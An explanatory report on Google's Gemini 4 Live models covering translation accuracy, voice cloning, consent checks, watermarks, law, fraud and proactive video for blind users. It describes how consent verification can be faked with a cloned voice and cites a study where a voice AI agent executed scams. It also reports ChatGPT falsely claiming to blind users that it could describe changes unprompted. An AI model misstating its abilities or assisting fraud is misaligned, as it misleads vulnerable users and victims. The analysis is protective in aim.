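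These results are least informative about languages with few recordings and translations to learn from. Developers usually have far more material for German than for Lao, so a good German score is weak evidence of how well a model translates Lao. Results from two pairs that include English may also not carry over to a pair without it, such as Hindi and Japanese. Google warned that the older model could confuse similar languages and struggle with non-native accents, and tests on a short list of major languages tend to leave out the speakers most affected by these problems.

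Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of speech, even within one language pair. In Koshkin and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate's English-to-German BLEU score ranged from 26.1 on talks at a computational linguistics conference to 43.7 on another collection. A hospital that needs Portuguese and Ukrainian would learn more from testing the model on 50 recorded appointments and having a bilingual nurse check the doses and dates than from the 0.64 figure.

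## Custom voice replication: how it works and what studies of voice cloning show

Voice replication copies a particular person's voice from a short recording. Google had already documented it for Gemini 3.8 Live, so it is less new than the launch coverage suggested. In recent listening studies, people had trouble telling cloned voices from real ones, and in one they did barely better than chance. Protection against misuse therefore depends more on who can use the feature and how Google checks the speaker's consent than on listeners recognizing a clone.

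### Preset voices

Most developers will not need to copy anyone's voice, since they can pick from more than 2,000 preset voices, which McNeal lists separately from replication. Gemini app users get a much smaller addition of new local accents from the US, the UK, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil.

Google's instructions for the earlier Live models list only 30 presets. Google Cloud's *Configure language and voice* gives each a name and a short description, such as "Firm" for Kore and "Breathy" for Enceladus. Developers can also adjust a voice with instructions, such as a request for an upbeat tone with a French accent.

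The larger library probably comes from two text-to-speech models that Google released on 23 September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS. These models read scripts aloud but do not hold conversations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* that they came with more than 2,000 ready-made voices, including some in Quebec French and Scots English.

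Flash TTS can also invent a voice from a written description. Google's examples include a Japanese dragon and a high-energy DJ from Melbourne. Google DeepMind's *Speech generation* reports that Flash TTS scored 71.4 on a test of this ability by the voice company Hume AI, just above ElevenLabs at 70.8. Its lead was much larger on accents, at 60.8 to 45.4. A company that only wants a distinctive voice could use an invented one and avoid the question of consent, although McNeal does not list this option for Gemini 4 Live.

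### How a model copies a voice without retraining

Engineers used to clone a voice by training a speech model further, often for hours, on recordings of one person. Newer models learn how voices differ by training on recordings of thousands of speakers, so they can imitate a new speaker from a short sample without further training. Researchers call this zero-shot cloning.

One design uses a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes a person's voice. Researchers also use these embeddings to score how closely a translated voice matches the original. Jia, Zhang and colleagues at Google described such a system in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (2018). They trained one network to tell speakers apart, then trained a speech synthesizer to read text in the voice described by that network's embedding. To copy a new voice, the system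 computes an embedding from a few seconds of speech and passes it to the synthesizer.

Another design treats the sample as the beginning of a recording that the model has to continue. Wang, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft took this approach in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023), which introduced a system called VALL-E. An audio compressor first turns each second of sound into 75 frames of eight codes each, so a three-second sample becomes 1,800 codes. The model then generates codes for the new speech according to a probability that it learned in training:

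P(new sound codes | words to be spoken, sound codes of the sample)

In real recordings, the voice rarely changes mid-sentence, so the model assigns a low probability to a change and keeps the voice it started with. It also tends to keep other properties of the sample, such as the speaker's mood and the sound of the room.

Google has not said which design its Live models use. Its recording advice, which fits either design, is to turn off fans and air conditioning, speak as if to a friend, and smile slightly, because the warmth carries over into the copied voice.

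A 15-second sample cannot contain everything about a voice. If the speaker never laughs or asks a question in it, the model has to infer how they would sound from similar speakers in its training data. The copy may have the right pitch and timbre but the wrong speech habits, which a relative would notice sooner than a stranger.

### Google's procedure

A restaurant that wants its telephone assistant to sound like its owner would start by recording the owner for 10 to 20 seconds. Google Cloud suggests reading either a passage about rainbows, recommended for overall quality, or a short story about a golden key, which draws out more emotion. The scripts are optional, so a clip from an old interview would also meet the technical requirements.

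The restaurant's application then sends the recording to Google's servers in the message that opens each call's session, where it would otherwise name a preset voice. Google Cloud says there is nothing to upload or train in advance.

Sending 15 seconds of sound adds a little data to each call. At 24,000 samples per second and two bytes per sample, the sound takes up 720 kilobytes. The application has to convert it to text characters for the message, which increases the size by a third, to 960 kilobytes. A company's server can send this almost instantly. A phone with an upload speed of 10 megabits per second would need about 0.8 seconds, once, before the conversation starts.

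Because the sample is sent each time, Google may have no stored voice to delete if the owner sells the restaurant and withdraws permission. Anyone with a copy of the file and access to the feature could still open another session with it. But Google also does not need to keep a library of people's voices, which would attract thieves.

Google offers developers more choice in text-to-speech. The description of Google's *Voice replication* mentions persistent voice IDs, which let an application reuse a saved voice, and "stateless client keys", which apparently leave storage to the developer.

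Developers can also pair a replicated voice with an avatar, including a custom one. This may suit a company that wants a virtual presenter, but it would make impersonation on a video call more convincing.

### What was new in December, and who may use it

Google Cloud's instructions covered voice replication before Gemini 4 Live came out, using Gemini 3.8 Live as the example. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor*, reported in September that the text-to-speech model Flash TTS could also replicate an authorized voice from 30 seconds of audio.

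The December change was probably in who could use voice replication. Google sells its models to developers through Google Cloud, which mainly serves larger businesses, and through the simpler Gemini API. According to a Sina Finance column published the day after the launch, replication is open to "Tier 3" projects on the Gemini API, with a check for spoken consent. Tier 3 is a usage level that developers reach mainly by spending more with Google. Consumers cannot yet copy their own voices in Google's apps, according to the same column.

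This is weak evidence, because the column carries a notice that AI wrote it from public information, but it is consistent with the September text-to-speech release, which had a similar consent check. A spending requirement would also make some sense as a safeguard, because it would tie each cloned voice to a customer with a payment history and prevent a fraudster who lost an account from replacing it immediately.

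### How providers check consent

For Flash TTS, Google requires a recording of the voice's owner giving consent. Its system checks that this recording and the voice sample come from the same person before it creates the voice, Constantin reports. Google Cloud's procedure for Live has no such step. The opening message in its example has fields for the voice sample and the audio format, but none for a consent recording. Google may check customers in some other way, such as by contract or before it turns the feature on.

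Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy applies in any case. It bans impersonating a person without disclosure in order to deceive, and using people's biometric data without legally required consent. Google can close an account under such a rule after a complaint, but the rule does nothing to stop the first call, unlike a matched recording.

OpenAI has stricter documented controls on voices made from recordings. Customers must apply through its sales team, and each organization can create at most 20 such voices. The speaker reads a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages, to confirm that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI using it. The request fails if the speaker changes the wording or if the sample comes from a different speaker. OpenAI saves the finished voice under an ID, so the organization can delete it later.

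OpenAI has looser rules for invented voices. Any API customer can create up to 100 from written descriptions, without a recording. OpenAI forbids children's voices and requests to imitate a named person, but a customer could still describe someone's voice without naming them.

Other companies have settled on similar checks:

| Provider | What the speaker must do | What the provider checks |
|---|---|---|
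| Google, text-to-speech | Record spoken consent | The speaker matches the sample |
| Google Cloud, Live models | No step in the published procedure | No check in the published procedure |
| OpenAI | Read a fixed sentence word for word | The wording, and that the speaker matches the sample |
| Microsoft, personal voice | Record a statement that acknowledges the customer's use of the voice | The speaker matches the sample |
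| Speechify, verified process | Read a phrase that Speechify issues | The wording, and that the speaker matches the cloned voice |

Microsoft requires the statement for every personal voice. Speechify is replacing an older system that required only a name and an email address from customers, and it will switch off the last unverified integrations, according to its *Voice cloning consent*.

That older approach was common until recently. Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning companies in March 2025 and found that four, including Speechify and ElevenLabs, had no technical means of confirming that the speaker had consented. Users only had to tick a box or make a similar declaration. ElevenLabs has a stricter process for its more elaborate "professional" clones, where the speaker must read a displayed text aloud.

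A matched recording is a real obstacle, but a determined person can get around it. Someone with another cloning tool could make the copied voice read OpenAI's fixed sentence and upload the result. The speaker check might pass because both recordings would sound like the same person. An attacker who can already clone the voice might still do this to get the better conversation that a leading voice model offers.

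Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes a design that makes faking a speaker's consent harder. Each time, the system generates a new sentence of about 20 words that names the model and states that the speaker agrees. The speaker has to say it into a microphone and cannot upload a file. Since some systems can copy a voice from one sentence, the same recording can also serve as the voice sample. A fraudster could then no longer combine an old interview with a separate consent clip, but playing synthetic speech into the microphone might still work.

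### Can people hear the difference?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners who heard a real voice and its clone judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. When listeners had to decide whether a voice was real or AI-generated, they correctly identified the AI voices about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

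Lavan, Irvine and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025). They compared human voices with clones of real people and with generic AI voices that did not copy anyone in particular. This table shows how often listeners took each kind for human:

| Kind of voice | Judged to be human |
|---|---|
| Real human voices | 62% |
| Clones of real people | 58% |
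| Generic AI voices | 41% |

The listeners judged 38% of the real voices and 42% of the clones to be fake. With equal numbers of each, they would have been right about (62 + 42) / 2 = 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The same calculation for the generic voices gives about 60%. Cloning therefore seems to have made the speech more believable as well as more personal, perhaps because a clone copies small irregularities that generic voices lack.

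Both studies used short recordings, and the listeners knew that some might be fake. People who answer the phone usually do not expect a fake voice, and a poor line may hide faults in the speech. However, hearing a close relative's voice for several minutes gives a person more to judge by than a few sentences from a stranger, and the person can ask the caller about something only the real relative would know.

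Neither study included Google's voices. Google DeepMind's page on speech generation gives scores for expressiveness, accents and listeners' preferences, but no figure for how closely a replicated voice resembles the original. Cloning systems have had more than a year to improve since these experiments, so the detection rates are more likely to be too high than too low for current models.

### Whether the watermark survives

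Software might detect a clone that listeners cannot recognize. Google's SynthID system adds a watermark to AI-generated content, a pattern that people do not notice but a detector can find. Constantin reports that, according to Google, every clip from its Gemini Audio models carries this watermark. PPC Land reports that Gemini 3.5 Live Translate had it in the sound itself, not in separate data. Gemini 4 Live's speech therefore very probably has it too, whether the voice is a preset or a copy.

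Replicated voices from Flash TTS also carry C2PA content credentials, a signed record of a file's origin. The credentials help with audiobooks and podcasts, which are distributed as files. A telephone call transmits only sound, so the watermark is the only mark that could reach the listener.

A watermark is hard to preserve over a phone line. Google's Live models produce 24,000 samples per second, which can represent frequencies up to 12,000 hertz. A traditional phone line carries 8,000 samples per second and nothing above 4,000 hertz, so it removes the upper two-thirds of the frequency range, along with any part of the watermark there. Compression and background noise may then damage the rest of the watermark.

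Google says it designed SynthID to withstand noise and MP3 compression, but independent studies of other audio watermarks give reason for caution. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) tested nine methods against 22 kinds of attack or distortion in *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, and none survived them all. Özer, Choi and colleagues at Sony tested four methods in *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* (2025). Neural compression, in which an AI model shrinks the sound and then reconstructs it, did the most damage, even to methods trained with it.

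These results do not show how SynthID would perform, because the researchers could only test methods whose code was available. For a rough test, developers could call an ordinary phone from a Gemini 4 Live application, record the call at the receiving end and submit the recording to Google's detector. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains that signed-in users of the Gemini app can check audio for SynthID.

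The detector is useful mainly after a call has ended, because a person who gets an urgent call from a supposed grandson would have to record it, hang up and upload the file. A positive result is strong evidence that a Google model produced the sound, but a negative result is much weaker evidence that the voice is real, because SynthID does not mark speech from other companies' models and the phone line may have destroyed the watermark.

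### The law in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, mainly state laws protect people against voice copying. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives people a right over their voice that covers simulations as well as recordings. It also allows lawsuits against companies whose tools are mainly intended for unauthorized copying. A general voice model with a consent check is unlikely to fit that description, but a customer who used it to imitate a singer without permission could be liable.

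A California law that took effect in January 2025 addresses consent that performers give without understanding it. A contract that lets a digital copy replace a performer's work cannot be enforced unless it gives a reasonably specific description of the uses or a lawyer or union represented the performer. A voice actor who signed a contract years ago allowing "all uses" of a recording may therefore not have agreed to let a company use a copy of their voice for its telephone agent.

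Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint, a set of measurements that identifies a person by voice. The providers' safeguards may also require this written consent, because software that matches a consent recording with a voice sample may have to compute a voiceprint.

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A business therefore generally needs the recipient's consent before it calls them with one, even if the owner of the voice has agreed. The restaurant would not need this consent to answer a customer's call in its owner's voice, but it might need it if the assistant called customers to offer a discount.

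The European Union's AI Act concentrates on labelling. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required developers of conversational systems to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. Developers must also mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it, which Google does with SynthID. Any extra time to comply for systems already on sale in August would not apply to a model released in December.

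Under the EU AI Act, businesses that use these systems must themselves disclose deepfakes, which include audio that resembles an existing person and would falsely appear authentic. A replica of the owner's voice on a restaurant's phone line probably qualifies, so the assistant should say at the start that it is an AI. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

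Consent falls under a different European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which treats a recording of an identifiable person as personal data. A company therefore needs a legal basis for using it. Consent is the safest basis in most cases, but the person can withdraw it, so a company that relies on it should be able to find and delete every copy of the sample, including those on its own servers.

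### Brand voices and people who have lost their speech

The Sina Finance column suggests that a company could use one replicated voice for all its customer calls, or that a tutoring service could replicate the voice of a teacher students already know. It gives no evidence that callers or students would prefer this. A preset voice is just as consistent, so replication only adds something if the audience already knows the voice. It may be worth the legal work for a company with a famous spokesperson, but probably not for a dental clinic.

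The benefit is much clearer for people who are losing their speech. Jennifer Wexton, a member of the US Congress with a degenerative brain disease, addressed the House of Representatives in July 2024 with an AI copy of her earlier voice. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a man with motor neurone disease whose brain implants let a system turn his attempts to speak into text with up to 97.5% accuracy. Software then read the text aloud in a voice modelled on his own from before the illness.

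Both of these people needed a system that would speak their exact words. A text-to-speech model such as Flash TTS fits that need better than Gemini 4 Live, which composes its own replies. A Live model could still help with errands, such as phoning a pharmacy in the user's voice to ask about a prescription.

The consent checks are a more serious problem for people who can no longer speak. They may have hours of old family videos that would make excellent samples, but they cannot read a consent sentence aloud. OpenAI fails any recording that diverges from the script, which would also exclude many people with slurred speech. People who expect to lose their voices could record consent in advance, but a fixed phrase helps only if they know which provider they will use. A provider could make an exception with written consent and confirmation from a doctor, but it would have to check those cases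 by hand.

### Impersonation and fraud

Criminals and political operatives have used cloned voices for several years. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call that used a copy of Joe Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the consultant responsible, $6 million. In the summer of 2025, someone using an AI imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted at least five officials, including three foreign ministers.

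The total harm is harder to measure. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, but that figure covers all impostor scams and doesn't separate out those that used a cloned voice. Many victims would not know whether the voice was cloned, given how poorly people in the listening studies could tell.

The New Hampshire call was a recording and the fake Rubio left voicemails, so neither could answer questions. A live model using a copied voice could answer a suspicious parent who asks which hospital the caller is in, and one person could run many such calls at once.

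Research on an earlier voice model shows that a scammer's side of the conversation can be automated. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to a web browser and had it attempt several frauds by voice, including stealing passwords and moving money between bank accounts. It succeeded in 36% of attempts, at an average cost of about $0.75 per success. The researchers played the victims and went along with the requests, so the result shows that the agent could carry out the steps but doesn't show whether it could persuade anyone. The agent also did not imitate a particular person, which voice replication would make possible.

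How much Gemini 4 Live adds to this danger depends mostly on Google's controls. Fraudsters can already get cloning software that asks for no proof of consent and adds no watermark, and many would choose it over a service that knows their payment details. Restricting access and requiring a matching consent recording would keep Google's model unattractive to them. If some customers can submit any 10-second clip, as the procedure published for Gemini 3.8 Live appears to allow, Google would be giving fraudsters a faster and more capable tool than most of the software they can already get.

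## Proactive video and visual responses: the design and the first trials

Google has published no test results for proactive video, the mode in which Gemini 4 Live speaks without being asked. In a recent benchmark, other AI systems that watched video often spoke at the right moment, but most also spoke at many wrong ones.

### Three visual features

Launch coverage mentions proactive video alongside other visual features that are easy to mistake for it:

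| Feature | What starts it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the camera picture | The user asks | "Which of these chocolate bars has the most cocoa?" |
| Proactive video | Something changes in the picture | The model says that the water is boiling |
| Visual responses in Search Live | The user asks | A diagram of a knot appears while the model explains how to tie it |

Google is offering proactive video to developers, McNeal reports, so most people will probably first meet it in other companies' apps.

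Search Live is the spoken version of Google Search. With Gemini 4 Live, it generates visuals that people can take in at a glance while they listen. According to its model card, the model produces only audio and text, so another part of Search probably draws the visuals. They suit information that is tedious to hear, such as a list of train times. The spoken answer still has to be complete on its own for people who are blind or have the phone in a pocket.

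### How a model decides whether to speak

In an ordinary voice conversation, the model replies when the user stops talking. Video has no such cue, so as the application sends new frames, the system has to keep deciding whether to speak about what it sees. At one decision per second, it makes 600 decisions in a ten-minute cooking session. If it wrongly speaks at 1% of them, it interrupts the cook six times.

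*OmniPro* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, describes a common design that uses a special token for silence. The model generates either that token, which the user never hears, or the start of a remark, so the same process determines both when it speaks and what it says. According to *Beyond Answering* (2026), the model JoyAI-VL-Interaction chooses every second whether to stay silent, respond or delegate the task. Engineers can also use polling, where a separate program prompts an ordinary model every second to check whether it should speak. Google has not said how Gemini 4 Live decides.

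Most of these systems wait for something the user has asked about. *Beyond Answering* introduces AURA 2.0, which also picks topics from the scene and starts conversations about them. This makes a needless remark harder to define, since people may disagree about whether a comment on a passing dog is welcome.

### Needless remarks and missed events

An assistant watching a pot can announce that the water is boiling when it is only simmering, or say nothing when it boils over. Making the assistant more cautious reduces false alarms but makes misses more likely. The right balance depends on the job. A cook can ignore a false alarm, while someone who needs to know about a wet floor may prefer several false alarms to one miss, although people stop listening after enough false alarms.

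Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *InteractionBench*, score both errors. For a request about a single event, such as "Tell me when the water boils", the two scores are:

Timing accuracy = 100 × (1 − delay in seconds / 5), with a minimum of 0

Silence compliance = 100 × (1 − number of needless remarks), with a minimum of 0

The researchers combine these with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low:

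Harmonic mean = 2 × timing × silence / (timing + silence)

The overall score is the average of this result and a score for the accuracy of what the assistant said.

Suppose the water boils after 60 seconds and the assistant correctly reports it at 62. It scores 100 for accuracy, 60 for timing and 100 for silence. The harmonic mean of timing and silence is 75, and averaging that with accuracy gives an overall score of 87.5. If the assistant had also announced a boil at 40 seconds, its silence score and the harmonic mean would both be zero, and the overall score would drop to 50.

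The benchmark has 1,060 questions and instructions for 812 videos. In 69 cases, the assistant should stay silent throughout because the event it is watching for never happens. Some videos also contain near misses, such as a basketball bouncing off the rim.

### How other systems perform

Song and colleagues tested systems that decide when to speak in different ways, and also asked volunteers to respond as the videos played. This table shows some of the results:

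| System | How it decides when to speak | Overall score | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Agent with tools | 59.1 | About 30 seconds per decision |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | Agent with tools | 56.0 | About 30 seconds per decision |
| Human volunteers | Their own judgement | 53.6 | Live |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Polling every second | 44.6 | Rarely keeps up |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Polling every second | 35.5 | Rarely keeps up |
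| Qwen3-VL-8B (Alibaba) | Polling every second | 34.8 | Usually keeps up |
| JoyAI-VL | Its own controller | 33.8 | Usually keeps up |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | Agent with tools | 29.4 | About 30 seconds per decision |

Two agents scored higher than the volunteers, but the scores don't count computing time. An agent that takes half a minute to detect boiling water can still get full marks for timing. The agents' accuracy scores on one task are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests the researchers tested them on a small sample. The systems that could keep up with live video scored about 20 points below the volunteers.

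The models' main weakness was speaking when they should have stayed silent. On requests to watch for a particular event, polled Claude Sonnet 5 scored 78.7 for timing and 11.1 for silence, while the volunteers scored 53.3 and 77.2. JoyAI-VL spoke in 89.9% of the cases where it should have said nothing.

When the researchers deleted a talkative system's replies at random, it got better at staying silent but worse at timing its replies. Developers who limit how many remarks the model can make may have the same problem.

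*From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) reports similar difficulties. It tested 12 models, four of them designed for proactive video, and concluded that current models are not good enough at deciding whether and when to step in. Both benchmarks came out in October, before Gemini 4 Live, so the new model may do better.

A system that ignores the video can also get a good timing score. If the eggs in a set of cooking videos usually take eight minutes, a system that always speaks at eight minutes will do well. *Speak When You See It* (2026) therefore compares published results on two other benchmarks with simple policies that never see the video. Song and colleagues' overall score is harder to inflate. A policy of speaking constantly got 98.8 for timing but zero overall, and none of the six scripted policies they tried scored above 15.6. Developers can test whether a model relies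 on the video by covering the camera and seeing whether it still speaks at the same times.

### Telling the model what to watch for

Google's older proactive audio setting, which lets the model ignore irrelevant speech, shows how a developer might control proactive video. In an example from Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities*, the developer tells the model to act as an Italian cooking assistant and join in only on that topic. The model stays silent while two people talk about French food, then answers when one of them asks how to make a pizza.

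*APM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that watch through a wearable camera, uses a more general instruction. The model should respond only when the current scene makes a response useful and the user can act on it, and should stay silent if the evidence is insufficient. It must also give a reason for each decision, including decisions to stay silent. Developers could use these reasons in testing to tell whether the model missed an event or detected it but classified it as unimportant.

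For the pot of water, a developer might write: "Tell the user once when the water reaches a full boil. Steam and small bubbles do not count. If you can no longer see the pot, say so." The first sentence defines the event and rules out repeats, and the second excludes earlier signs that could be mistaken for it. Without the third, a user who hears nothing cannot tell whether the water is still heating or the phone has slipped.

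The older models also limit video sessions to two minutes unless the developer turns on context compression. That is shorter than the average InteractionBench video, which lasts 159 seconds, and the time a large pot of water takes to boil. Watching also costs money when nothing happens, since Google Cloud charged for the audio a model listened to while it stayed silent.

### Walking at one frame per second

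The earlier Live models have a maximum rate of one video frame per second, according to Google's developer guide. Google Cloud still gave that rate in November 2026, and Google has not announced a different one for Gemini 4 Live, so the same rate is the safest assumption.

A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 1.4 metres between frames. The table shows the longest delay before the walker has heard the three-word warning "Step down ahead", assuming no opener or network delay. The model is assumed to start speaking 0.39 seconds after it receives the frame, as in the timing test with spoken puzzles, and to say three words per second.

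| Step | Time (seconds) | Distance walked (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| The step comes into view just after a frame, so the model has to wait for the next one | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| The model starts to speak | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| The model finishes the warning | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Total | 2.39 | 3.35 |

The camera would therefore need a clear view of the step from at least 3.4 metres away, plus the distance the walker needs to stop. The average wait for a frame would be half a second, which reduces the 3.4 metres to about 2.6. The camera may see a staircase at the end of a corridor from that far away, but not a door that opens just ahead.

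Moving hazards are harder still. One frame may not show whether a car is moving, so the model might need a second frame. A car approaching at 50 kilometres per hour gets about 14 metres closer between frames.

Turning the camera quickly also leaves gaps. If a camera captures a 60-degree view and the user turns it 90 degrees in the second between frames, a 30-degree strip appears in neither frame. *Wo! Google Gemini live is getting close* (SeasonKing, 2025), a post on a forum for blind and low-vision people, describes a possible example. Gemini Live could not find an earbud case after a quick sweep of the room, and recognized it only when the phone was pointing straight at it from close up.

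Resolution is another limit. Firebase recommends frames of 768 by 768 pixels, so a door sign that takes up a twentieth of the picture's width would be about 38 pixels wide, probably too few to make out more than a couple of letters.

A higher frame rate would shorten the delay but probably wouldn't stop unnecessary remarks. Song and colleagues found that giving systems more frames did little to improve their silence scores.

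### Studies with blind and low-vision users

People who cannot see the scene could benefit most from an assistant that speaks up, but a wrong description could also harm them most. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) watched six blind people and two with low vision use ChatGPT's live video to compare groceries, look for an umbrella and find their way around unfamiliar places. Two researchers stayed beside them for safety.

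ChatGPT was useful when the picture was still and the question was clear. It correctly told one participant which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa, and it told another how to tilt a label to reduce the glare.

ChatGPT could not alert users unprompted when something came into view. All eight participants tried to get continuous descriptions, and none succeeded. One man said he would rotate a spice bottle and asked ChatGPT to tell him when it could read the main label. It agreed, then said nothing while he turned the bottle all the way round. A woman looking for an umbrella had to ask ChatGPT 18 times whether it could see the umbrella before she found it.

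ChatGPT also wrongly told one participant, who had doubted it, that it could describe anything new without a question. He then moved the camera around and heard nothing. This is arguably worse than an open refusal, because a user who believes the claim may take silence to mean that the way is clear.

Directions were mostly inaccurate or unclear. In one case, ChatGPT told a woman there was a staircase behind her when there was none. The app warned users not to rely on it for navigation, but the warning appeared only briefly on the screen, and screen-reader users could not access it.

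Participants generally used the descriptions to supplement skills they already had. In corridors, those with white canes asked about lifts and signs, and seldom about obstacles the cane would find. One participant suggested that if the assistant knew he was looking for stairs, it should tell him when a sign for them appeared. Proactive video is well suited to such a request because a remark about a distant sign is still useful two seconds late, and a false one usually does less harm than a false report of a clear path.

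Eight participants are enough to reveal these failures but too few to measure how often they happen, and OpenAI may have improved the feature since. Google's new model is designed to offer what these participants wanted from ChatGPT.

Other assistants have been tried by small groups too, so comparisons between them are weak.

*I Can See Forever!* (2025) describes a study in which eight volunteers used a video assistant from the Chinese company Zhipu. Only five of them had severe visual impairments. The other three were sighted people in blindfolds, who lack the skills that Chang and colleagues' participants relied on. Tasks included finding an object in a room and climbing stairs while the assistant described the height of the steps.

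An assistant can also describe a scene correctly without helping the user. *VIABench* (2026), a benchmark built from videos that blind people recorded, includes a request to check the time left on a washing machine. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro either read out the time or explained how to move the camera to make the display legible. Two smaller open models replied that the control panel showed the remaining time, which does not help someone who cannot see it. *Sighted by Default* (2025), which draws on interviews with 15 blind and low-vision people, is about correcting the assumption in live assistants that the user can see.

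False reports of change are a particular danger for proactive video, since changes prompt the model to speak. *StateScribe* (2026) lists common errors that AI models made when describing what had changed in a place, such as wrongly reporting that someone had removed a hand-grip exerciser from a desk or that a shopping cart had disappeared. A moving camera could easily cause such mistakes, because an object that is only out of the picture may seem to have left the room.

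Users may not catch these errors. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), blind and low-vision people kept diaries while using an app based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They reported high trust and satisfaction, although the app's accuracy varied considerably between situations. They asked follow-up questions in 375 of 551 entries, often about small details or the exact words on a label. Users should therefore be able to question an unprompted remark easily. If the model says "There's a sign ahead," for example, the remark is more useful if the model can also read the sign when asked.

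### Guided Vision

Google had already moved in this direction with Guided Vision, a Gemini Live feature that describes what is in front of the user. Android Authority's *Google’s Guided Vision turns Gemini Live into a real-world visual guide* (2026) reported on 1 September that the feature could help people read fine print, order from a menu and find household objects. The announcement came three months before Gemini 4 Live, so early users of Guided Vision were using an older model.

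These tasks closely resemble those in Chang and colleagues' study, which suggests a test. A user could ask Guided Vision to say when it sees a set of keys, then move the phone slowly around the room without speaking again. If the user has to keep asking, the feature is only answering questions about the picture.

### The Aira pilot

Aira connects blind and low-vision people by video call with trained human interpreters, who describe what the camera shows. Danielsen (2025) reported in *Google and Aira Launch AI Visual Interpreter Pilot Project* that the two companies announced their partnership at Google's 2025 developer conference. They planned to build an AI visual interpreter by combining Aira's data and experience with Google DeepMind's models.

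Blind and low-vision people join a waiting list to become "trusted testers". Testers open Aira's app, connect to the AI and start a video feed. Aira suggested they ask where the cat is, whether a carton of milk has expired or where the keys are on a counter. The prototype can also react to changes in the picture and describe what it sees as the camera moves, according to Google DeepMind's *Project Astra*.

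Aira's human interpreters helped Google adapt the prototype to the people who would use it, and they provide live professional oversight during the trial. In Double Tap's *Inside Aira’s AI Future with Google DeepMind*, an interview for a programme on accessible technology, Aira's chief executive, Troy Otillio, explained why humans would remain central to the company's service.

Google and Aira have published no results from the pilot, nor any figures for the number of testers, the AI's error rate or how often an interpreter had to step in. The number of interventions would be especially informative, because a tester may complete a task even though the AI failed if an interpreter corrects a wrong direction before the tester follows it. A success rate published without that number would make the AI look safer than it would be without an interpreter.

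Otillio also discussed Aira's use of customers' data with their consent, but that consent cannot cover strangers who walk past the camera. Proactive video could record more of them than video used to answer a question about a milk carton, because the camera has to stay on while the model waits for something to happen.

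## Prices and availability

Google began rolling out both models on 2 December, though companies that use Google Meet through Workspace, Google's paid office suite, probably have to wait for the translation model. Press reports put Gemini 4 Live at about $0.023 per minute of active audio, the same as its predecessor. At those rates, a ten-minute call in which the model speaks half the time costs about 14 cents, but it could cost more than five times as much if Google charges again for the earlier conversation at every turn.

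### Where each model is available

This table combines McNeal's launch-day report with Faisal's from the following day. "Rolling out" means Google had started the release, but some users may not have had it yet.

| Product | Model | Who it is for | Status on 2 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Live | Consumers | Available |
| Antigravity, Google's tool for programming with AI agents | Live | Developers | Available |
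| Search Live | Live | Consumers | Rolling out |
| Google AI Studio, a website for trying out models | Both | Developers | Rolling out |
| Gemini Live API | Both | Developers | Rolling out |
| Google Translate, on Android and iOS | Live Translate | Consumers worldwide | Rolling out |
| Google Meet, with a Google AI subscription | Live Translate | Paying consumers | Rolling out |
| Google Meet, with Workspace | Live Translate | Companies | Promised, but reports conflict |
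| Gemini for business | Live Translate | Companies | Promised |
| Gemini eyewear | Both | Buyers in the United States and South Korea | Due on 10 December |

McNeal reports that Workspace customers will have to wait a little longer for the new translation model in Meet, but Faisal includes eligible Workspace subscribers in the rollout. TrustList agrees with McNeal, citing news reports that Google AI subscribers get the feature first and Workspace accounts soon after. Google's model card lists both Meet and Gemini for business, but such a list can include products that Google hasn't updated yet. A company planning a bilingual meeting should therefore check its own account first. The previous translation model reached business users of Meet on the day it came out in June.

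In the Translate app, the new model works with any headphones. Faisal says it covers 4,900 language pairs, compared with the 2,000 Google advertised in 2025. Much of the difference may come from counting each direction separately, such as Hindi to English and English to Hindi, which gives 4,830 pairs for 70 languages. The 4,900 figure is 70 times 70, which would also count each language paired with itself.

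### Who makes the Gemini eyewear

Samsung developed the glasses' hardware, the eyewear brands Gentle Monster and Warby Parker designed the frames, and Google supplies Gemini and the operating system, Android XR. Samsung and Google both present the glasses as their own. Samsung (2026) introduced them in July as part of its Galaxy range, developed with the two brands. *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair* (Izadi, 2026) calls them Google's eyewear, designed by the brands and engineered by Samsung.

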